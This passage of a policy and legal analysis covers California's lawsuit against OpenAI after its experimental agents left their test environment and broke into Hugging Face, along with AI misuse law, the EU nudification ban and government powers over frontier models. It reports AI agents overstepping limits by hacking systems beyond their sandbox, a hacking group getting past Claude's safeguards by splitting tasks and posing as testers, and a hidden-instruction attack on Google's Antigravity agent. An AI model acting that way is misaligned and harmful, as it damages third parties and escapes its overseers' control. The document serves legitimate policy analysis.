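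The nuisance claim is more ambitious. The state argues that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk if OpenAI loses control again, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. OpenAI could answer that a risk to everyone is different from an injury to everyone, and that its agents broke into a limited number of systems. To meet that objection, the state lists other targets, including databases of code that many applications use, informational websites, and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

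The state also has to show that OpenAI could have prevented this. According to Lecher (2026), *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office. His objection has some force, since Anthropic reported break-ins at three organisations. But it could hurt OpenAI's legal defence, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem,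 it is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen it.

### The part SB 53 plays

The title page of the state's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, California's law on frontier models, but SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

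Bonta most likely chose the older laws because of what a court can order under them. SB 53 provides for fines, but he wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and return any money it obtained improperly, along with any profits from the alleged violations.

SB 53 also fits the facts awkwardly. Its incident reporting rules mostly require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and no source on the Hugging Face attack mentions any of these. The duty to follow a published safety framework fits better. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use it in February 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company itself rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk (Fortune (2026)). To bring such a case over Hugging Face, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke a particular promise in its published framework,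 not just an unpublished internal policy. The state says that OpenAI has withheld much of what it knows, which would make this difficult to prove.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, citing the July incident, according to the technology blogger Goryachev. He reads the company as arguing that public safety requires more than developers finding their own failures. If the state is right that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI did not find this failure itself.

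### Other legal action

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, together with a law firm, sued OpenAI in the first known lawsuit over the attack. Hugging Face is not the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, and relies on a new state law that bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

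The computer crime law covers people who gain access to a computer "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI had no permission, but whether it acted knowingly is less clear if it found out days later. The nonprofit can point to warning signs that OpenAI allegedly missed, although missing a sign is closer to carelessness than to knowledge. Bonta's suit avoids this problem because it concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public.

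A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released" in July, but OpenAI was still testing it. The mistake is understandable, since the model did reach the outside world, but many of the duties in AI law depend on whether a model has been released or is still being tested.

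### Who had to be told

According to the state, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, since a loss of control might mean anything from opening a forbidden web page to taking over a server. Outsiders cannot judge how serious they were without the details. The state says OpenAI refused to provide them and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

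SB 53 may well not have required OpenAI to report any of the 80. If an incident causes none of the listed harms, the law requires a report only if the model deceived its developer, and getting past a barrier is not necessarily deception. If an agent finds a flaw in the software that isolates it and goes through, OpenAI can say the agent deceived nobody. The law's wording fits a false log entry better, though the flaw may be more worrying.

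The EU's reporting duty has a similar gap, because a "serious incident" requires serious harm. Access to five datasets might qualify if they contained personal information and the access violated those people's rights. New York's 72-hour deadline did not yet apply. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, and here that was Hugging Face, the victim.

The authorities learned about the attack mainly because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. They learned about most of the other incidents because an investigator asked. A subpoena is a reasonable way to get such information, but an investigator has to suspect something before sending one.

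### What the penalties could amount to

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than it costs to employ a few engineers for a year. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so 80 violations could cost a single defendant up to $80 million. The state would have to prove that each incident broke the law.

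If OpenAI misled the public, the court may instead count each misleading message as a violation, and the company has a very large number of customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of misleading communications, for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. That penalty was imposed under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. OpenAI's penalty could therefore be anything from negligible to very large, depending more on how many people it misled than on how many computers its agents broke into.

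The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover is a larger threat to OpenAI than California's consumer law, and its size is easier to predict. But the threat is less certain, because the Commission can impose the fine only if the Act applies to what happened, whereas California's law clearly applies to what OpenAI told its customers.

For OpenAI, a court order may matter more than either. A judge could in principle require the company to isolate its tests better or have outsiders monitor them, which would affect every model it develops afterwards. The judge would have to decide how secure a test environment needs to be, a technical question that the laws on frontier models leave mostly to developers.

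### How long it took

The agents' attack on Hugging Face took two and a half days. The EU's formal requests became public about three months later, and Bonta sued four months after the attack. By 6 December the Commission still had not opened formal proceedings.

Four months is fast for a state lawsuit against a large company, and Bonta managed it partly because he did not have to wait for new legislation. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only two months when Virkkunen announced the first requests. Neither authority can fairly be blamed for not stopping the attack, since OpenAI itself had not noticed it and only someone monitoring the test could have stopped it. The authorities' speed therefore matters mainly for future tests.

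Those tests are continuing during the litigation. The state says the models OpenAI is now developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. A trial on claims this new could easily take years, so by the time a court decides whether OpenAI was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, the company will probably be testing models far more capable than the ones that carried it out.

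## Laws against malicious use of AI

When somebody uses AI to commit a crime, the law can punish that person, ban products made for misuse, or require developers to make misuse harder. Three cases show that each approach works against some offenders and fails against others.

Phillips (2026) reports in *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* that a federal judge sent a man to prison in November 2026 for cheating the creators of a memecoin, a kind of novelty cryptocurrency. The man used AI cloning software to pose as a popular online streamer and took about $260,000 for a fake endorsement deal.

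The second is a hacking group, most likely backed by the Chinese state, that used agents based on Anthropic's Claude for espionage. Anthropic disclosed this in November 2025 and said the group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a few.

The third case is hypothetical but ordinary. A university student downloads an image model whose developer published its weights, retrains it so it no longer refuses any request, and makes a realistic nude picture of an adult classmate.

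### Punishing the person

Most criminal laws define an offence by what someone does and intends, whatever tool they use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Someone who orders an AI agent to break into a hospital's network commits the same crime as someone who types the commands themselves. American wire fraud law covers schemes to get money by deception over electronic communications, including those that use a cloned voice. Federal law on biological weapons covers anyone who knowingly develops or acquires a pathogen for use as a weapon, or tries to, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. Asking a chatbot about pathogens is not a crime in itself, but a prosecutor could use the conversation as evidence of an attempt.

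Many laws against sharing intimate pictures without consent assumed that a camera had taken the picture, so legislators need new offences to cover pictures made with AI. The US Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries", or deepfakes (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). The forgery must show an identifiable person and look real to a reasonable viewer. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish one without consent, or to threaten to. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it.

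The first person convicted under the Act was an Ohio man who had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images and sent some to a victim's co-workers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. In September 2026, a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Publishing a forgery carries at most two years, or three if it shows a minor, so the other two offences, which predate the Act, probably account for most of the sentence.

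His case also shows how slowly this approach can work. According to Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026), police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 after a woman reported him, but he went on harassing his victims once he was out of jail. He was easy to identify because he phoned and texted the people he was threatening. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases are becoming harder to prosecute (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026).

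Courts also consider motive and constitutional rights. The first man sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake laws had made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl. He avoided jail after the judge found "no malicious motive", according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). In August 2026, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse material at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing the material.

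Criminal law works best against the Florida fraudster. He lived where the police could arrest him, and existing fraud law covered what he did, although the punishment came only after the theft. Criminal law does very little against the hackers. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial.

Countries differ on whether making an intimate deepfake of someone without their consent is a crime in itself. The US Take It Down Act criminalises publishing such an image or threatening to publish it, but not making it. In England and Wales, a 2025 law makes it an offence to create one, even if it is never shared. EU countries have until June 2027 to criminalise making these images and then sharing them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

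The Take It Down Act has a separate rule for removing intimate images, which victims usually want more than a trial. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces the rule. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. Free speech advocates object that people could abuse the system to censor others. Platforms have good reason to delete an image when in doubt, since they have two days to decide and the fine is for leaving it up.

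### The practices Article 5 bans

An authority that can ban a product does not have to wait for a victim. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the broadest ban of this kind. The eight practices it has prohibited since February 2025 are, in brief:

- manipulating or deceiving people so that they make decisions that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in the same way;
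- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

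A company or a government might do most of these things openly. The ban on deception is the closest to the Florida case and might cover a system sold for running scams. It would probably not cover a voice-cloning program that film studios use for dubbing, even if a fraudster also buys it. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that bans like these target narrowly defined forms of misuse and do not require anyone to anticipate new ones.

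Ordinary criminal law can sometimes stop an AI product without a special ban. A Ukrainian developer spent a year in American custody for running OnlyFake, an AI website that produced fake identity documents. A Manhattan judge decided that the year was enough punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

### The ban on nudification

None of the eight original bans covered AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of people without their consent. In its annual review of the list, the European Commission called this a potential gap, according to a Portuguese government summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported a ban, arguing that existing EU law mainly dealt with how such pictures spread on platforms. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*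 (2026) also called for a mandatory consent request when a system depicts real people.

The 2026 amendment added both bans, with effect from 2 December. A provider breaks them if its system is intended to make the prohibited material. A provider can also break them with a general tool, under a rule that has several parts. Suppose a company sells a photo editor that changes pictures on request, and users discover that it will undress people.

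1. The result has to be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the company designed or trained the editor. If it happened once and nobody can repeat it, the company has not broken the ban.
2. Users must be able to get the result without "significant technical modification". Rewording a request is clearly not a modification of that kind.
3. The editor must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the result, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

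All three must hold, so the company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's amendment lists examples such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

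The legislators gave no figure for "sufficiently". If users make a million attempts a month to undress someone in a picture and the filters stop 99% of them, 10,000 pictures still get through. Whether that counts as reliable prevention probably depends on how well the best competitors' filters work, so the standard will become stricter as filters improve. This is sensible for a technology that changes so quickly, but it leaves small companies unsure how effective their filters must be.

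The ban on intimate pictures covers only realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It excludes cartoons and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Many of the pictures that Grok users made in January 2026 put real women in bikinis. Article 5 would not prohibit a tool that did only this, even if the results were humiliating.

Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material, so one who gets such a picture by accident does not break it. The ban does not cover the student either, because as a private user he is not a deployer.

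Enforcement has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. It is too soon to judge the law, but these operators did not withdraw in advance, even though the ban carries the Act's highest fines. Anonymous operators abroad may not expect to pay them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the supervision of Article 5 highly fragmented, which makes it easier for such operators to stay online until they see whether the ban is enforced.

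American authorities have fewer legal powers against "nudify" tools. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC wrote to 12 websites telling them to stop offering these tools. But the Take It Down Act only prohibits publishing the pictures the tools produce and failing to remove them. It doesn't prohibit selling the software.

### Duties on developers

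A developer can refuse a request or close an account while a crime is still being prepared. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out the most detailed duties to do so. Signatories must examine whether their models significantly lower the barriers for attackers or increase the damage they could do, both with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and through cyberattacks. For example, a developer might test whether novices get further in planning to make a toxin with the model than with only a search engine. The code's third misuse risk is harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

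The safeguards a signatory adds must withstand attempts to break them, such as "jailbreaking" (wording requests to get around a model's rules).

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. The code's measures against theft include encryption, limits on who has access, precautions against dishonest staff, independent testing and simulated attacks. Gardhouse and colleagues point out a newer method of theft, which is to hijack the AI agents that work inside an AI company and use them as trusted insiders.

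Hijacking also endangers customers. In one incident that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, attackers hid instructions in a website that led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code. Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist manipulation by outsiders, but only from December 2027, and coding agents are not usually high-risk. The vulnerabilities the article lists, such as poisoned training data, mostly involve tampering at a single point, so they poorly describe an attack that steers an agent through a long series of innocent actions.

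These duties fit the Florida fraud case poorly, because the fraudster deceived a few people rather than a large population, and voice-cloning software is unlikely to run on a model with systemic risk. They suit the hacking case much better. No court could reach the hackers, but Anthropic could see what their accounts were doing, and it banned the accounts and warned the organisations under attack. It did so voluntarily, before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking the model rules.

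### Harm in small steps

The hackers got as far as they did partly because they divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its defences. Gardhouse and colleagues' main criticism of the code concerns this kind of misuse. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, such as a question about how to build an illegal weapon, and much less well against harm that comes from a long sequence of actions, several tools or several agents. They describe a hijacked financial or health adviser that gives sensible answers in every conversation but gradually steers its user's choices. Outside evaluations at fixed intervals are also likely to miss misuse that develops over weeks.

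One reply is to look at everything an account has done. A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and each step the attacker takes is only 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest security tester. If the steps are independent, the odds that the account belongs to an attacker after *n* steps are:

odds = (1 ÷ 10,000) × 1.2ⁿ

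The odds hardly change after one step, but after 50 steps 1.2ⁿ is about 9,100 and the odds are close to even. That is enough to have a person review the account, but not to close it automatically, since about half of the accounts flagged this way would belong to honest customers.

An attacker can respond by spreading the 50 steps over ten accounts. Each account then shows only five steps, which raise the odds by a factor of just 2.5, to about one in 4,000, so the developer also has to work out which accounts belong together. This monitoring means analysing the activity of every customer, including honest ones. The EU's legislators accept monitoring as a safeguard against nudification, but only if it fully complies with privacy law.

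A developer can also restrict who gets its most capable model, offering it first to a few vetted customers and admitting more as evidence of safe use accumulates. Gardhouse and colleagues find this more promising than filters, but note that it gives the developer no influence over how a customer builds the model into an agent. Restricting access would have stopped the hackers only if they had failed the vetting, and a state can set up a company that looks legitimate.

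### Marking what AI makes

Developers can also make deception harder by marking synthetic content. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must add a machine-readable mark that is as robust as is technically feasible, and deployers who make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The maximum fine for leaving out the mark is less than half the fine for breaking Article 5, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The industry may write a code of practice for marking, and the Commission can impose common rules if it finds that code inadequate.

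Unlike the AI Act, China's labelling measures also require platforms to check uploads. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of who received the copy for at least six months, which could help the police find a fraudster.

Marks help most when content passes through a platform that checks for them. They would have done little to help the memecoin's creators unless the creators' own software had checked for a mark and warned them. A fraudster will not disclose that his voice is cloned, even if the law requires it. The hackers wanted access to computers, so a mark on Claude's output would not have hindered them.

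### Models anyone can download

The student's case is the hardest because the developer gave up control when it published the weights, so it cannot close his account or monitor what he does. The code's rules against theft no longer apply either, since they protect a model only until the developer publicly releases it or securely deletes it.

The AI Act exempts much open-source AI from its lighter duties, but not from Article 5. Whether the image model's developer has broken the ban depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the legislators did not define. If the student had to assemble thousands of pictures and retrain the model for days, the developer has a strong defence. If he only had to download and install a small add-on that somebody else had made, it is hard to call the modification significant. The legislators wrote that a developer's duty to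 correct misuse depends on what is reasonable for the way it releases the system, and named open-source releases as an example. They seem to accept that a developer cannot recall files from strangers' computers.

Someone who alters a model may not have a developer's duties either. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. But if the student offered his altered model to the public as a nudification app, he would be the provider of a system intended for that purpose, and Article 5 would clearly apply.

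Supporters of open release argue that it lets researchers examine models and small companies build on them without depending on a few large firms. They can also point out that keeping a model closed does not stop determined attackers, as the Claude case shows. But Anthropic could cut the hackers off once it noticed them. If they had used an openly released model on their own computers, nobody outside the group could have cut off their access.

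For developers who intend to publish a model, the useful precautions therefore come before release. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for users to extract. They can also offer the model as a monitored service first, and publish the weights only after seeing how people try to misuse it. Neither precaution affects models that people have already downloaded.

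## Government power to approve, block or halt AI models

Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published, so a government that wants to approve or block a model has to act before then. China makes companies pass a check before they offer chatbots and similar services to the public. The US government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models before release, and members of Congress have proposed letting it block a release.

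### Four different powers

A government with a power of review can examine a new model before its release, but the company may release it whatever the examiners find. If the government has a power of approval, the company must wait for permission. If the government has only a power to stop a model, the company can release it without permission, but the government can order the company to withdraw it or switch it off. Limits on the pace of development apply earlier. For example, a government could cap the computing power a company may use for training, or make it wait between models.

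Requiring approval for a model and having the power to stop it can lead to the same result, but the results differ when officials cannot decide whether the model is dangerous. The model then stays off the market if it needs approval first, but remains on sale if officials only have the power to stop it.

| Power | China | EU | US federal government | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Yes, for most public chatbots | Companies that follow the code send the AI Office a report | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | No |
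| Approval before release | In effect, for the same services | Not for general-purpose models | No | No |
| Order to stop a model | The regulator can suspend a service | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No power specific to AI models | Only through a court, under general laws |
| Limit on pace | No | No | No | No |

No government in the table limits how fast its own companies develop AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it later loosened the rules. The restrictions slow Chinese developers, but their purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China, and American companies can train models as large as they can afford.

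### China's check before public release

China's measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company assesses its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office makes the final decision. The company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the regulator has accepted the filing. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that builds on an already accepted model needs only a simpler registration.

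China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the requirements for the assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on a random 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

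The 31 risks are mostly about content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. A model that can break into a hospital's network could still pass. The measures cover only services for the public, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test would not have needed a filing. China has shown that a government can run an approval system for hundreds of AI services without stopping its industry, but not that such a system catches dangerous behaviour, because China's does not test for it.

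### From fighting state laws to reviewing models

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which targeted state regulation of AI. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), he wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 different sets of rules. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered most onerous within 90 days and make the states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

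Trump also asked two advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. Their draft could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI. The list of exceptions did not name laws on the safety of frontier models, but it ended with "other topics" for the advisers to settle.

The order did not cancel any state law. A president can direct federal lawyers and money, but only Congress or a court can override a state statute. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

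By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was worried about AI models themselves. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) attributes the change partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. Trump cancelled one version of an executive order in May and signed another, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the signed order asks for a month of early access, down from 90 days in a previous draft.

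The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process it sets up has three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and defending computers, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
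3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. News reports often describe it as a period before public release, but the public may get the model later than the partners do. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

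The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August and had no plan to publish it (SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026)).

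### How voluntary the review is

Commentators disagree about whether American companies now need permission. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* jokes that the executive order leaves them "voluntold", meaning told to volunteer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

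The text of the order supports Axios. Trump calls the framework voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also has no provision for refusing a release. If the NSA found on day 20 that a model could take over power stations, and the developer still wanted to release it on day 31, the agency could object and warn the power companies and the president, but the order gives it no power to stop the release.

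The claim that this is approval in practice may still be true, because companies face pressure to cooperate. They sell to the government, need its goodwill on chips and electricity, and would look reckless if they ignored an NSA warning and an accident soon followed. They may also have promised more than the order asks. If the unpublished framework includes signed agreements, a company might have been free to refuse to sign but not to break the agreement afterwards. Section 3(c) does not prevent such agreements, nor does it stop Congress from requiring a licence or the president from relying on another law.

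The review is voluntary in law, but outsiders cannot tell how free companies are to refuse it in practice. Informal pressure, unlike a formal licensing decision, comes with no published criteria or right of appeal, and it can depend on who is on good terms with the White House.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. It adds that the public does not know what a covered frontier model is. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests, since they do not depend on AI companies for money. It also wants published criteria for trusted partners.

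The review tests only skill at cyber operations, so it would not cover a model that deceives its developer but is mediocre at hacking. It also happens shortly before release, whereas the Hugging Face agents did their damage while still in the laboratory.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed two documents, only one of which concerns safety. The first was an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but gave the government no new power over AI models. The legal definition stayed the same, although Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

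The second was the "morally binding" accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor are each to check that this monitoring works, and a committee of independent board members is to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

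*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

The accord had no dates at first. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold the board committee's first review. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

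Under the accord, the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so the company sets its own standard, as it does with the safety frameworks under SB 53. For example, if a developer's only control over its test agents were a program that reads their logs once a week, the developer could pass as long as the program ran every week. An auditor might well object to such a weak control, but the accord does not strictly require the auditor to judge whether controls are adequate.

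Signing the accord was voluntary, but companies that break its promises could still face legal consequences. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises as a deceptive practice, and California is using a similar argument against OpenAI. A signatory that told customers it had an independent auditor but never hired one would run a real legal risk, particularly since the FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force.

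### SB 1047 and the first fight over a shutdown duty

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.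 The largest fines would have been based on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, with a limit of 10% of that cost for a first violation that caused serious harm.

Under the bill, developers would have judged the risk of their models themselves without needing state approval, and the state would have had to go to court to challenge their judgment. Opponents argued that the bill would still end the open release of powerful models, because developers would worry about being held responsible for what strangers did with them. To account for this, the shutdown duty excluded copies the developer did not control. Developers could therefore have complied, but a shutdown would not have reached the copies a malicious user was most likely to have.

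Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it regulated models based on how much they cost, not how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This was a fair criticism of the threshold but a weaker reason for having no rule at all. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold but omits the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

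### The bills before Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. By 17 September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the proposals below are best read as drafts for the next Congress.

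| Proposal | Status on 6 December 2026 | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, revised since | Government evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, a power to block models, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
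| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | No deployment without taking part in government testing |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026, not introduced | A power to block a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

Hashim and colleagues describe the first three as the serious contenders. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, but they differ in whether developers could release models by default. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release its model until the regulator agreed. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, so the regulator would have to act to keep a model off the market.

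The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in overseeing work inside AI companies, so it comes closest to dealing with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator working inside the company might notice agents leaving their test environment before the victim does. The draft would also make developers liable for some of what their models do on their own. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not have applied until mid-2028 even if Congress had passed the draft the day it was published. One of its three named House sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican.

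The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is an older bill that would give the job to the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that deployed one without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

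In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres for AI. This would limit the pace of development without requiring anyone to evaluate models, because construction is easy to observe. But companies would keep the computing power they already have, and the moratorium would block data centres meant for medical research as well as those meant for more dangerous models.

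Other ideas are less developed. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for most technology bills, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". It also describes a reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as a long way from a deal. A kill switch law would have to specify who may use the switch and on what evidence. It would also have to specify how the switch would stop an agent that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

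### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress can make a federal law a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, if a federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 30 days, a floor would let California keep its 15-day deadline and New York its 72-hour deadline. A ceiling would replace both with the 30-day deadline.
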